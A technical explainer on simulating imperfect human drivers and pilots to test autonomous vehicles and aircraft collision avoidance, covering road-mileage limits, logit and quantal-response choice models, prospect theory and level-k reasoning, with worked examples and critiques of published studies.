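# Modelling Imperfect Human Drivers and Pilots in Simulations that Test Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft

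## Why safety tests need simulated people who make mistakes

Automated cars share the road with human drivers, and collision avoidance systems in airliners work only if pilots act on their advice. Engineers who test either kind of machine in simulation therefore have to simulate people too. A human model is a program that takes in what a driver or pilot could observe at a given moment and returns what that person does next, such as braking, changing lanes, climbing or carrying on as before. Traffic engineers first used these models to study congestion and flow. For safety testing, the models must also make mistakes, because accidents often begin when someone reacts late, guesses wrong or misreads another person. If the simulated people never do these things, the machine being tested, called the system under test, can pass even if it is unsafe.

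### What road mileage can prove

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, worked out how far: Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took as their benchmark the American road death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a car has probability R of getting through any one mile without a fatal failure. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ, so a tester who has seen n clean miles can claim reliability R with confidence

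C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of this estimate, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

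Those fleet sizes are out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project and the largest operator today, reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Its autonomous mileage had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

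This mileage is enough to compare injury rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Deaths are about seventy times rarer than reported injuries, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to show a significant difference in fatal crashes. The 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million, using the version of the formula that allows for failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% is a stricter goal than showing that it is below a limit. It requires data on (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

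Waymo also pools its miles across successive versions of its software and hardware, so they don't measure the safety of any single version. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Most importantly, the evidence comes only after the public has shared the road with the car. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that large-scale road testing before other checks may put other traffic at unreasonable risk. Waymo itself uses the road record as a check after release, and decides whether to release each new version by other means.

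### What a simulation test consists of

A simulation test starts from a scenario, such as another car cutting in, and a few numbers that describe it, such as the cars' speeds, the gap between them and how sharply the other car moves over. Engineers take plausible ranges for these numbers from recorded traffic, draw many combinations and simulate each one. At each short time step, the program sends observations to the system under test, receives its steering and braking commands, moves all the vehicles and checks for collisions. The engineers learn which combinations end in a collision. If they also know how often each combination occurs on real roads, they can estimate an accident rate.

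A simulation that tests an autonomous car also has to move the cars around it. The simplest method is replay, in which those cars follow recorded paths. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), found that common simulators still either use replay or steer the other cars by simple rules. Replay is less realistic than it looks because, although every movement really happened, the recorded drivers were responding to a different car from the one being tested.

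Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the second 20 metres behind the first. Engineers replace the first car with the system under test, which brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian near the kerb whom the recorded driver ignored. The recorded follower continues at 15 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by ½ × 3 × t² metres and closes after 3.7 seconds. The test logs a rear-end crash at a closing speed of 11 metres per second, which no attentive driver would have caused. If a driver model controls the follower instead and brakes equally hard after a reaction time of one second, the delay shortens the gap by 15 metres and the follower stops 5 metres behind the first car. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the follower would need a gap of more than 22.5 metres to stop in time, so the cars collide.

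The test result for the braking car therefore depends on the reaction time of the driver behind it. Replay can show a crash that a real driver would have avoided, because the recorded driver doesn't react to the automated car, while a model that reacts instantly can miss a real crash. These cases matter because front-to-rear collisions make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's count. Replay can also make the system under test look better than it is. A recorded driver who slowed to let someone merge will slow again in the replay, even if the automated car cuts in aggressively.

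The remedy is closed-loop simulation, in which the other agents react to what the system under test does. The program runs each agent's model at every step, using updated observations. In open-loop use, the model produces a whole path from the opening situation, and the agent follows it without changes. Researchers use the term "sim agent" for a road user controlled by a model instead of a recording.

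### The jobs a human model can do

The most familiar use of simulated people is as drivers in the surrounding traffic. Wang and colleagues want a driver model to move like a human and to account for interactions with other vehicles. They warn that a model with carefully tuned settings can follow convincing paths and still respond badly to nearby vehicles. The simulated drivers must also vary, because aggressive and defensive drivers create dangers of different severity.

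In aircraft simulations, the human model often represents part of the safety system itself, because the aircraft changes course only when the pilot acts on the collision avoidance system's advice. The model must therefore give the probability that the pilot complies, the delay before the pilot responds, and the strength and direction of the manoeuvre. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) describes how pilots combine the advice with information from their instruments and the view from the window before they decide, so the model also needs more information than the alert provides.

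A third use of simulated people is as a benchmark. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and a simulation needs that phrase written as a program. Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising a risk in time and "competent" to mean skill in an emergency. Routine driving reveals little of that skill, so they prefer data from experienced drivers in critical situations. The benchmark must avoid both carelessness, which would let a risky car pass, and excessive caution, which would reward a car that holds up other traffic.

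Human models can also generate hazards. Models of ordinary driving reproduce drivers' observable behaviour, while cognitive models also represent how a driver gathers information and understands the situation. A driver simulated with a cognitive model can therefore make a mistake through inattention that no engineer wrote into the scenario. For this use, the model must make the mistakes that people make, and for the same reasons. If the test is meant to estimate an accident rate, the model must also make them as often as people do.

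No single model meets all these demands. A benchmark driver should be better than average, but realistic traffic includes drivers of every ability, along with their bad moments. A simulated road with only benchmark drivers would therefore be safer than any real road.

### Reasonable choices under limits

Few of the mistakes that matter are random. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term bounded rationality for how people with limited information, time and mental capacity make reasonable but not optimal choices. One form is satisficing, in which a person stops searching once they find an option that is good enough. Lee and Wolpert cite an experiment in which people were given a list of sums and promised prize money equal to the answer of whichever sum they chose. The arithmetic was easy but took effort, and most people stopped once they had found a high enough answer.

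Drivers work under similar limits. They can hardly measure a gap in metres, so the simulated drivers in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) know only whether a nearby car is close, at a nominal distance or far, and whether it is approaching, stable or moving away. A policy gives the probability of each action based on these observations. For example, a driver might brake in 90% of the cases in which the car ahead is close and approaching, and change lane in the rest. A utility, called reward in reinforcement learning, represents the driver's goals as a number that measures how much the driver prefers an outcome. Li and colleagues base theirs on safety, speed, following distance and effort, with by far the largest weight on safety.

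Suppose Ana wants to merge from a slip road just as Ben comes up in the lane beside it. Each pair of invented numbers gives Ana's utility, then Ben's.

| | Ben slows | Ben keeps his speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana merges** | 2, 0 | −50, −50 |
| **Ana waits** | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |

Ana's best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given what she assumes about Ben. If she is sure that he will slow, she should merge, because that gives her 2 instead of −1. If she is sure that he will keep his speed, she should wait. If she is unsure, she should merge only if she thinks the chance that he will slow is above 50/53, or about 94%.

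A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each driver's policy is a best response to the other's. In one equilibrium, Ana merges and Ben slows. In another, Ana waits and Ben keeps his speed. Neither produces a crash. In a third, both drivers choose at random, each trying to go first about 6% of the time, and they clash about three times in a thousand. In all three, each driver knows exactly how likely the other is to give way.

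Real drivers have no such knowledge. Suppose Ana is 97% confident that Ben will slow, when drivers like him do so only 80% of the time. By her estimate, merging is worth 2 × 0.97 − 50 × 0.03 = 0.44 and waiting is worth −0.97, so she merges, and one time in five Ben does not slow. She reasons correctly from a mistaken belief. A simulation in which everyone predicts everyone else correctly leaves out this kind of accident.

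### TCAS and the pilot it assumes

Aviation safety tests can depend heavily on the model of one person. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control and is the last layer of protection against mid-air collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires it on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers.

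TCAS monitors the surrounding airspace and warns pilots of nearby traffic. When it detects a threat, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend, on a cockpit display and by voice ("Climb, climb!"). In the simplified version of the logic that Lee and Wolpert programmed, the system first checks distance and altitude for a possible collision. It then picks the direction that would leave the greatest vertical separation, and finally a strength, such as a climb at 25 or 42 feet per second. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that their advisories are in opposite directions. All advisories are vertical because the system's horizontal measurements are too noisy. TCAS also projects every flight path as a straight line and ignores flight plans, which leads to many false alarms, especially when aircraft approach closely spaced parallel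 runways.

The designers of TCAS had to assume how pilots would respond to an advisory. Their standard pilot waits 5 seconds, accelerates the aircraft up or down at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity), and then flies the advised manoeuvre precisely. If the aircraft is level and the advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second, this pilot reaches that rate about 3 seconds after responding and has climbed about 336 feet by 20 seconds after the advisory. Each further second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes 9 seconds to respond climbs 100 feet less. Safety analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within that vertical distance and within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who descends by mistake, but otherwise responds in the standard way, ends up about 336 feet below the starting height. Pilots are trained to give the standard response,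 but their actual responses vary widely.

### The order of the work

To put a more lifelike person into a test, researchers first have to choose what job the model will do and which human limits matter for it, such as reaction time, attention or beliefs about others. They then turn those limits into a policy, using theory, recordings or both. Next, they check the policy against what real drivers or pilots did, preferably in situations that weren't used to build it. Running the test makes sense only after this check, and it often takes special methods because the accidents of interest are so rare. Finally, researchers judge whether they can trust the resulting number. An error in an early step can go unnoticed through all the later ones. For example, cutting the reaction time by half a second turned the rear-end crash between the two cars into a clean stop.

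## Giving simulated drivers noisy and biased choices

The simplest way to make an ideal driver fallible is to keep the driver's goals and add noise to the choice. Suppose a driver waits at a junction where going is worth 2 and yielding is worth 3. A perfect optimiser always yields, while a noisy driver usually yields but sometimes goes. The noisy driver goes less often when yielding is better by a wider margin.

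### The logit choice rule

Most models of noisy drivers use the logit choice rule, which robotics researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. If Q(a) is the expected utility of action a, the driver chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σ exp(λQ(b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the driver, and λ is the rationality parameter. With two actions, only the difference between their utilities matters. At the junction that difference is 1, so the chance of going is 1/(1 + exp(λ)): 50% at λ = 0, 27% at λ = 1 and 5% at λ = 3.

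*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the formula. It is the most random rule that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, so it adds no further assumptions. It also describes someone who has to spend effort to find out which option is best. Random-utility models instead assume that people misjudge each option by a random amount and then pick the one that looks best. The two approaches lead to the same formula if the misjudgements are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

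The rule makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones, which is plausible, but it also makes the predicted rate of serious mistakes very sensitive to λ. A driver makes a mistake that lowers utility by 10 units about once in 22,000 choices at λ = 1, and about once in 3,000 at λ = 0.8. A 20% error in λ would be hard to notice in everyday driving, yet it changes the rate of this mistake sevenfold.

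### How the modeller's choices change the result

In the formula, λ appears only as a multiplier of utility. If the modeller rescales the junction's utilities to 20 and 30, λ = 0.1 gives the same behaviour as λ = 1 did before. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the utilities is known, and the modeller cannot estimate the two separately from choice data alone.

In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) fitted a two-driver version of the rule to 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. They estimated 216 utility coefficients together with six values of λ, which ranged from 1.23 to 2.35, and interpreted the differences in λ as evidence that automated cars choose more consistently than human drivers. But doubling a λ and halving the coefficients it multiplies leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Only a penalty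 on large coefficients distinguishes between the two solutions, and it always favours the larger λ, up to the permitted maximum of 10. Values around 2 therefore reflect where the search stopped and are little evidence of anyone's rationality. Fixing the scale of the utilities before estimating λ would solve this problem.

The list of actions also affects how often the simulated driver chooses each one. If a programmer lists "yield" twice, as two almost identical ways of braking that are each worth 3, the chance of going at λ = 1 falls from 27% to about 16%, even though the traffic situation is the same. A driver model with five strengths of braking and two of accelerating has a similar built-in tendency to brake.

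Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave this way by asking online participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The logit rule predicts that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The researchers' rule divides each option's weight, exp(λQ), by a measure of how many similar options there are. It predicts 47.5% for the second group and restores the 27% in the junction example. The experiment is too small to distinguish 41% from 47.5%, but it is evidence against the logit rule's prediction of 23%.

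The effect of λ also depends on how often the simulated driver chooses. If the driver at λ = 3 makes a fresh choice ten times a second, a 5% chance of going at each step becomes a 77% chance of going at some point within three seconds. When the driver can reverse an action, such as a small change of speed, the random errors largely cancel out instead. The modeller therefore has to decide how long each choice lasts, and a λ fitted with one time step doesn't carry over to another.

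### When each driver expects the other's noise

The logit rule needs an expected utility for each action, and in traffic that depends on what other drivers do. Suppose two identical cars reach a narrow gap at the same moment. A car that goes earns 2 if the other yields and −10 if both go, and a car that yields earns 0. If the other car goes with probability p, going is worth

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p.

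In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, this equals the value of yielding, which is zero, so p = 1/6. Both cars then go in 1/36 of encounters, or 2.8%.

It isn't enough to add noise to this solution. When p = 1/6, going and yielding are worth the same, so a logit driver would go half the time whatever the value of λ. Each driver's expectation of the other would then be wrong. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey resolved this with the quantal response equilibrium, in which all agents choose noisily, favouring better actions, and each correctly expects the others' noise. For the two cars, p must satisfy

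p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − 12p))).

At λ = 1, the probability of going is about 0.256. If the other car goes that often, going is worth −1.07, and the logit rule then gives the same probability.

| λ | Chance that each car goes | Chance that both go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Nash equilibrium | 16.7% | 2.8% |

Moderate noise thus more than doubles the number of clashes, even though both drivers know about it and allow for it.

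The game has other solutions at λ = 1. In one, the first car goes 88% of the time and the second almost never, so both go in only about 0.02% of encounters, compared with 6.5% when each car goes 25.6% of the time. Both solutions have the same utilities and λ, so a tester has to know which equilibrium the software found. The calculation can also fail to converge. A program that keeps feeding its latest p back into the formula ends up jumping between 88% and nearly zero instead of settling at 25.6%. Averaging each new value with the last one fixes this.

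A quantal response equilibrium still assumes that drivers are right about one another on average. It therefore can't represent Ana, who was 97% sure that Ben would slow when the true probability was 80%. Capturing her kind of mistake requires a model in which drivers reason to a limited depth.

### Fitting λ to real left turns

The usual way to estimate λ is to choose the value that makes the recorded actions most probable. In a game this is circular, because each driver's probabilities depend on the other's, and both depend on λ. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem for left turns across oncoming traffic. The study used 819 frames from drone videos of two junctions in Florida, each frame showing a turning car in conflict with an oncoming car.

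At each step the turning car chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the oncoming car chooses from five values between −2 and 2 m/s². Utility combines progress, right of way and safety, which is based on when each car would reach the point where their paths cross. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which partly fixes the scale. Each car has a separate λ for each distance from the crossing point, rather than a single value.

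The fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts with every action equally likely and λ = 2. A small neural network adjusts the utility weights and the values of λ to make the recorded actions more likely, while the current probabilities stay fixed. The program then recalculates both drivers' probabilities from the new values. It repeats these two steps until the probabilities change by less than 0.01, which took 15 rounds. The oncoming driver's fitted λ rises steadily as the car nears the crossing point, while the turning driver's peaks 12 metres away.

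The fitted model predicted 78.8% of the turning cars' actions and 78.5% of the oncoming cars'. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Lian and colleagues kept the version that scored best on the test data. The sample of 819 frames is also small, and would last only 27 seconds if the frames were consecutive and recorded at 30 a second. The researchers report no comparable accuracy for a Nash model.

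The comparison with Nash comes from 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting speeds and distances. The fitted model had 19 collisions, the same model with its starting values had 15, and a Nash model in which each car picks one action with certainty had 23. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The models differed more clearly in how long encounters took, which averaged 9.1 seconds with the fitted model and 10.2 with Nash, whose drivers tended to brake hard and wait. In one example with two evenly matched cars, the oncoming car gave way in the Nash model. In the fitted model, the oncoming car went first while the turning car crept forward, accelerating at 0.6 m/s², as many real drivers do to show that they want to turn.

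For safety testing, how the simulation uses the probabilities matters more than any of these results. Each simulated driver blends its most likely action with the average of all its actions instead of drawing one at random. At a distance, the average dominates. In another example, the oncoming car started with a 29% chance of braking at 2 m/s² and a 16% chance of accelerating at 2 m/s². Under the published formula, it brakes at about 0.35 m/s². Averaging gives smooth driving but removes the rare bad choices that safety tests are meant to find. To keep those choices, a tester has to sample from the probabilities.

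### EvoQRE

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends the quantal response equilibrium from small games, such as two cars with a few accelerations each, to scenes with several cars and continuous movements. For each simulated driver, a neural network learns to estimate Q, the long-run utility of a movement given how the others drive. The driver's policy is a blend of ten bell curves over possible movements. The drivers train inside a pretrained network that predicts how traffic evolves, using reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift towards those that earn more. The method is meant to reward randomness as well as utility, with a weight of 1/λ on randomness.

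The data are 100,000 training and 20,000 validation segments from the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and 1,500 scenarios from nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving software. EvoQRE scored 2.83 bits per action, where a score one bit lower means that the model gave the recorded drivers' movements twice the probability. A rival model with perfectly rational drivers scored 3.44, so EvoQRE gave the real movements about 1.5 times the probability. VBD, a generative model that learns from recordings, scored 2.87, and its difference from EvoQRE is within the variation between training runs. The evidence therefore favours noisy drivers over perfectly rational ones, but doesn't show that modelling an equilibrium is better than imitating recorded drivers.

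EvoQRE's collision rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.1% for the perfectly rational drivers. Each run lasted eight seconds, so if the rate is the share of runs with a collision, there was about one collision every 11 minutes of simulated traffic. That is low for a simulator but far higher than the rate on any real road, so it can't be used directly as an accident rate.

Testers can also change λ to make scenarios more or less dangerous. Cars came within three seconds of a collision in 34.2% of scenarios at λ = 2 and in 8.1% at λ = 15. To find the value that fits real drivers, Pham and colleagues tried seven candidates and then refined the best one. They solved the whole game again for each candidate, because Q changes whenever the other drivers' noise does. The fitted λ averaged 7.2, with a spread of 2.8 across scenarios. It was about 9.1 for highway merging and 5.4 for unprotected left turns.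 Raising λ by 2.8 cuts the odds of a mistake that loses one unit of utility by a factor of 16.

The theory behind the method has a flaw. Pham and colleagues describe learning as a gradual change in π(a), the probability of action a, and give two equations for it that they call equivalent. Write Q̄ for the driver's average utility, n for the number of actions and τ for 1/λ. The mutation equation, named after its constant drift towards random choice, is

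dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[Q(a) − Q̄] + τ[1/n − π(a)].

The logarithmic equation is

d log π(a)/dt = Q(a) − Q̄ − τ log π(a) + c,

where c is the same for every action and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Learning stops where the rate of change is zero. For the logarithmic equation, that point is the logit rule. For the mutation equation it is

π(a) = (τ/n) / (τ + Q̄ − Q(a)),

which is a different rule. At the junction where going is worth 2 and yielding 3, the difference grows quickly with λ:

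| λ | Chance of going, logarithmic equation | Chance of going, mutation equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

EvoQRE raises λ to 10 during training. At that level, the mistake is about a thousand times as common under the mutation equation as under logit choice. A simulator that uses the equation as if it gave logit choices will therefore produce far too many serious errors.

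The update used in the convergence proof matches neither equation. At each step of size η, it multiplies π(a) by exp(ηλQ(a)) and rescales the total to 1. The update has no term that restores randomness, so if the utilities stay fixed, repeated updates converge to choosing the best action every time. Raising the old probability to the power 1 − η before multiplying would lead to the logit rule instead. The proof that EvoQRE reaches a quantal response equilibrium therefore fails as written, but a measurement supports the claim. On 500 held-out situations, the trained policies were close to logit responses, with an average divergence of 0.023. Pham and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be several equilibria, and that a model in which drivers choose independently cannot represent explicit coordination such as taking turns.

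### Prospect theory and systematic bias

Noise in the logit rule never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. If most people choose the worse of two actions, no value of λ can reproduce that behavior. The closest match is at λ = 0, where both actions are equally likely.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, found such a case. They asked 30 online participants to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice, but more people chose to stop. This held whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide, and whether they were told the probability or had to infer it from what had happened to other cars.

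The researchers explain this with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between risks. It changes both parts of the expected-utility calculation. A value function replaces each outcome x, measured as a gain or loss from a reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −κ(−x)^β for losses.

Exponents below 1 make each further dollar count for less, and κ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains. A weighting function then distorts the probabilities:

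w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The weighting function for losses has the same form but its own exponent. When γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The theory is "cumulative" because w applies to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome (or, for losses, at least as badly). An outcome's weight is the difference between w at that outcome and w at the next better one (or, for losses, the next worse one). Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1, multiply each by its outcome's value, and use the sum in place of Q in the logit rule, which makes their simulated driver both biased and noisy.

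Suppose the fine for lateness is $40. Accelerating has an expected cost of 5% of $500, or $25, so a logit driver accelerates more often than not. But with an exponent of 0.67, a 5% chance carries a weight of 11.5%. If the driver values money in proportion to its amount, the risk of a ticket feels like a loss of $58, and the driver is more likely to stop. Other settings of the theory produce a driver who takes the risk and accelerates.

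The biased model predicted the participants' choices better than the purely noisy one, especially where people chose the worse option. It has six adjustable parameters and the noisy model has one, so some advantage was to be expected. The participants were also answering questions rather than driving. A simpler explanation than distorted probabilities is that some people dislike running red lights whatever the fine, and the model's utility function leaves out that dislike.

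There is less evidence from actual driving. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) applied prospect theory to 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout entry without a stop sign, where the entering driver either merged ahead of the circulating car or waited. The researchers learned the entering driver's utilities from recorded paths and used the two cars' arrival times to estimate the chance that the circulating car would yield. They then fitted prospect theory's value and weighting functions. The value exponent α was 0.98, which makes the value function almost a straight line. The weighting exponent γ was 0.67, so a 5% chance counts as 11.5% and a 95% chance as 84%.

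The model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based only on which car would arrive first. A neural network reached 97% when frames from the same encounter could appear in both training and test data, but only 65% on new encounters. These results show that explicit utilities help when data are scarce, but not that drivers distort probabilities, because Sun and colleagues never tested the same utilities with an ordinary logit rule. Their printed formula also applies the weight for the other car yielding to the outcome in which it does not yield. If their program did the same, the fitted γ doesn't have its usual meaning.

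### When noise is enough

Recorded choices can show whether a test needs a model with bias or only one with noise. Under the logit rule, drivers split evenly between two actions only when the utilities are equal, and λ sets how sharply the split changes as the utilities move apart. If the recorded drivers also split evenly when the utilities are equal, noise is probably enough. This is most likely when drivers know the outcome of each action, as when a light is certain to change in five seconds.

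If the crossing lies elsewhere, the drivers have a bias or the modeller has left something out of the utilities. Varying the probabilities while keeping the payoffs fixed can distinguish between these explanations. An omitted factor such as a fixed dislike of running red lights pushes people towards stopping at every level of risk, whereas prospect theory predicts a bias that makes them too cautious when the chance of a ticket is small and not cautious enough when it is large.

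Kwon and colleagues found that bias matters most when the options have similar expected utilities. If one action is far better, both models predict it. Bias is also likely to matter when there is a small chance of a large loss, because the weighting function departs most from the true probability there. In the yellow-light example, an optimising or logit model would have too few drivers stop, so an automated car following them would face too few sudden stops in the test.

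Bias can also make a driver repeat the same error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) says that the usual rule fails to capture people who are consistently suboptimal, and applies the randomness to whole policies instead of separate paths. The simulation can then draw one policy for each driver and keep it throughout the encounter, so a driver who underestimates gaps does so every time. In a test, this driver is more dangerous than one whose errors cancel out from moment to moment. However, noise and prospect theory both assume that the driver has already seen the other car, so neither models slow or missed perception.

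## Simulating drivers who think only a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning can reproduce Ana's overconfidence that Ben would slow down, because it gives each driver a simple and often mistaken idea of how the others think. Economists developed it in the mid-1990s to explain how people behave in laboratory games.

A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering what anyone else might do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow gap, a driver scores 2 for going alone, −10 for a clash and 0 for yielding. If level-0 drivers always go, a level-1 driver yields. A level-2 driver expects the other car to yield, and goes. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver therefore pass without trouble. Two level-2 drivers collide because each expects the other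 to yield, and two level-1 drivers wait for each other.

### Training one level at a time

A driver on a highway makes a long series of choices among many moving cars, so nobody can work out the best response by hand. Li and colleagues found it by reinforcement learning, using a procedure that researchers had already tried on simulated pilots:

1. Write a level-0 rule.
2. Fill the road with level-0 cars and add one learner.
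3. Train the learner until its average reward stops rising.
4. Freeze the learner's policy and call it level 1.
5. Fill the road with level-1 cars, add a new learner and repeat the training to get level 2.

The simulated road has three lanes, and level-0 drivers look only at the car in front. They brake gently if that car is close and holding its distance, or at a nominal distance and approaching. They brake hard if it is close and approaching. In all other cases they keep their speed. They never accelerate or change lanes.

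The learner sees the car ahead and the nearest cars in front and behind in each adjacent lane. It registers each of these five cars as "close" (within 21 metres), "nominal" (up to 42) or "far" (up to 63), and as making one of three movements. The driver sees nothing beyond 63 metres. The learner also knows which of the three lanes it is in, which makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible observations. The driver has seven actions: carry on, speed up or slow down at either 2.5 or 5 m/s², or move one lane left or right. A lane change takes two seconds, and the driver can't abandon it.

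The reward at each step is

R = 10,000c + 5v + h + e.

The safety term c is −1 if another car enters the driver's safety zone, a 6 by 2 metre box around the car, and 0 otherwise. The speed term v is the car's speed minus 80 km/h, converted to metres per second and divided by 2.5. The headway term h is −1, 0 or 1 when the distance to the car ahead is close, nominal or far. The effort term e is 0 for carrying on, −5 for hard braking or acceleration, and −1 for anything else. At the top speed of 98 km/h, v is 2, so a driver earns 10 points a second more than at 80 km/h. One safety violation cancels out about 17 minutes of that gain. The simulated drivers therefore put heavy weight on safety, and they end up in unsafe situations mainly because they predict other cars wrongly.

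Training starts with all seven actions equally likely. The program estimates the long-run reward that follows each action and gradually raises the probability of the best one. Because the simulated driver sees only part of the road, the method guarantees only a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best possible.

There are also so many possible observations that some rarely come up in training. *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (Li, 2021) shows training runs of about 50,000 episodes, each with at most 200 one-second steps. That allows an average of 56 visits to each possible observation, and common situations take up most of them. After training, the program assigns the level-0 action to any observation that came up too rarely. This matters for safety tests because the moments before a crash are rare, and in some of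 them the level-1 and level-2 drivers follow the level-0 rule.

Li and colleagues stopped at level 2 because laboratory experiments seldom find people who reason further. Drivers at the two trained levels can behave differently. When the lane ahead is clear but a car in the next lane is only slightly in front, a level-1 driver accelerates, while a level-2 driver holds its speed because a level-1 driver in the other car might cut in.

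### Two controllers in mixed traffic

Li and colleagues used these drivers to test two published controllers for automated cars, which they adapted to the simulator. One is a decision tree that tries all 49 sequences of two actions and picks the one with the highest reward, assuming that every other car keeps its lane and speed. The other treats driving as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. It picks the action with the best outcome if the two cars behind respond in the way that is worst for the automated car.

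In traffic made up only of level-0 cars, neither controller had any safety-zone violations. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds for each number of cars, drawing each surrounding car's level at random, with a 10% chance of level 0, 60% of level 1 and 30% of level 2. Both controllers had many violations, and the Stackelberg controller was less safe. In 20-car traffic, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8% of runs. If the risk is constant during a run, that is about one violation every nine minutes. A violation isn't always a crash, because the safety zone is slightly larger than the car, but real highway drivers don't come this close to one another so often.

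Many of the violations happened when two cars changed lanes at once. In one pattern, the automated car moves left to overtake a slower car just as the slower car moves left to overtake a third. If the two cars' centres are 25 metres apart and the automated car is 10 m/s faster, they are only 5 metres apart after the two-second lane change, and their safety zones overlap. In the other pattern, the automated car and a car two lanes away move into the middle lane from opposite sides. Neither pattern can occur in level-0 traffic, where the other cars never change lanes, so a controller that expects them to stay in lane looks safe there.

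The simulator contributes to these failures because it doesn't let the automated car abandon a lane change. Li acknowledges that the car might avoid many of the violations if it could. The violation rate therefore probably exaggerates the danger, although the controllers' weakness is real.

Violations are most common at medium density. On a nearly empty road, cars seldom meet. As traffic thickens, they get in each other's way more often, until drivers have so little room that they mostly stay in their lanes. Li notes that real crash rates rise and fall with density in the same way. Li also partly attributes the drop at high density to the low speeds of a traffic jam, but that explanation doesn't fit the simulator well, because its cars can't go below 62 km/h and even the fullest road in the thesis has only ten cars per lane per kilometre.

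Engineers can also use the simulator to tune a controller. Li and colleagues gave more weight to the first of the decision tree's two actions and made the car switch to the level-0 rule at 23 metres instead of 21. These changes cut the violation rate from 31.8% to 27.5%. With 10,000 runs for each setting, the difference is too large to be due to chance, but the gain applies only to traffic made up of these simulated drivers.

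### Giving drivers a wider view

Li and colleagues stored a separate value for every combination of observation and action, which limits how much a simulated driver can observe. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) replaces the table with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action and can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. On the paper's five-lane highway, a driver observes up to nine cars, including some two lanes away. With three distances and three movements for each car, there are about 1.9 billion (3¹⁸ × 5) possible observations. Each level trained for 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, so the learner encountered at most about one observation in 3,900. A second version of the model, which uses exact distances and speeds instead of categories, matched recorded highway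 choices much more often.

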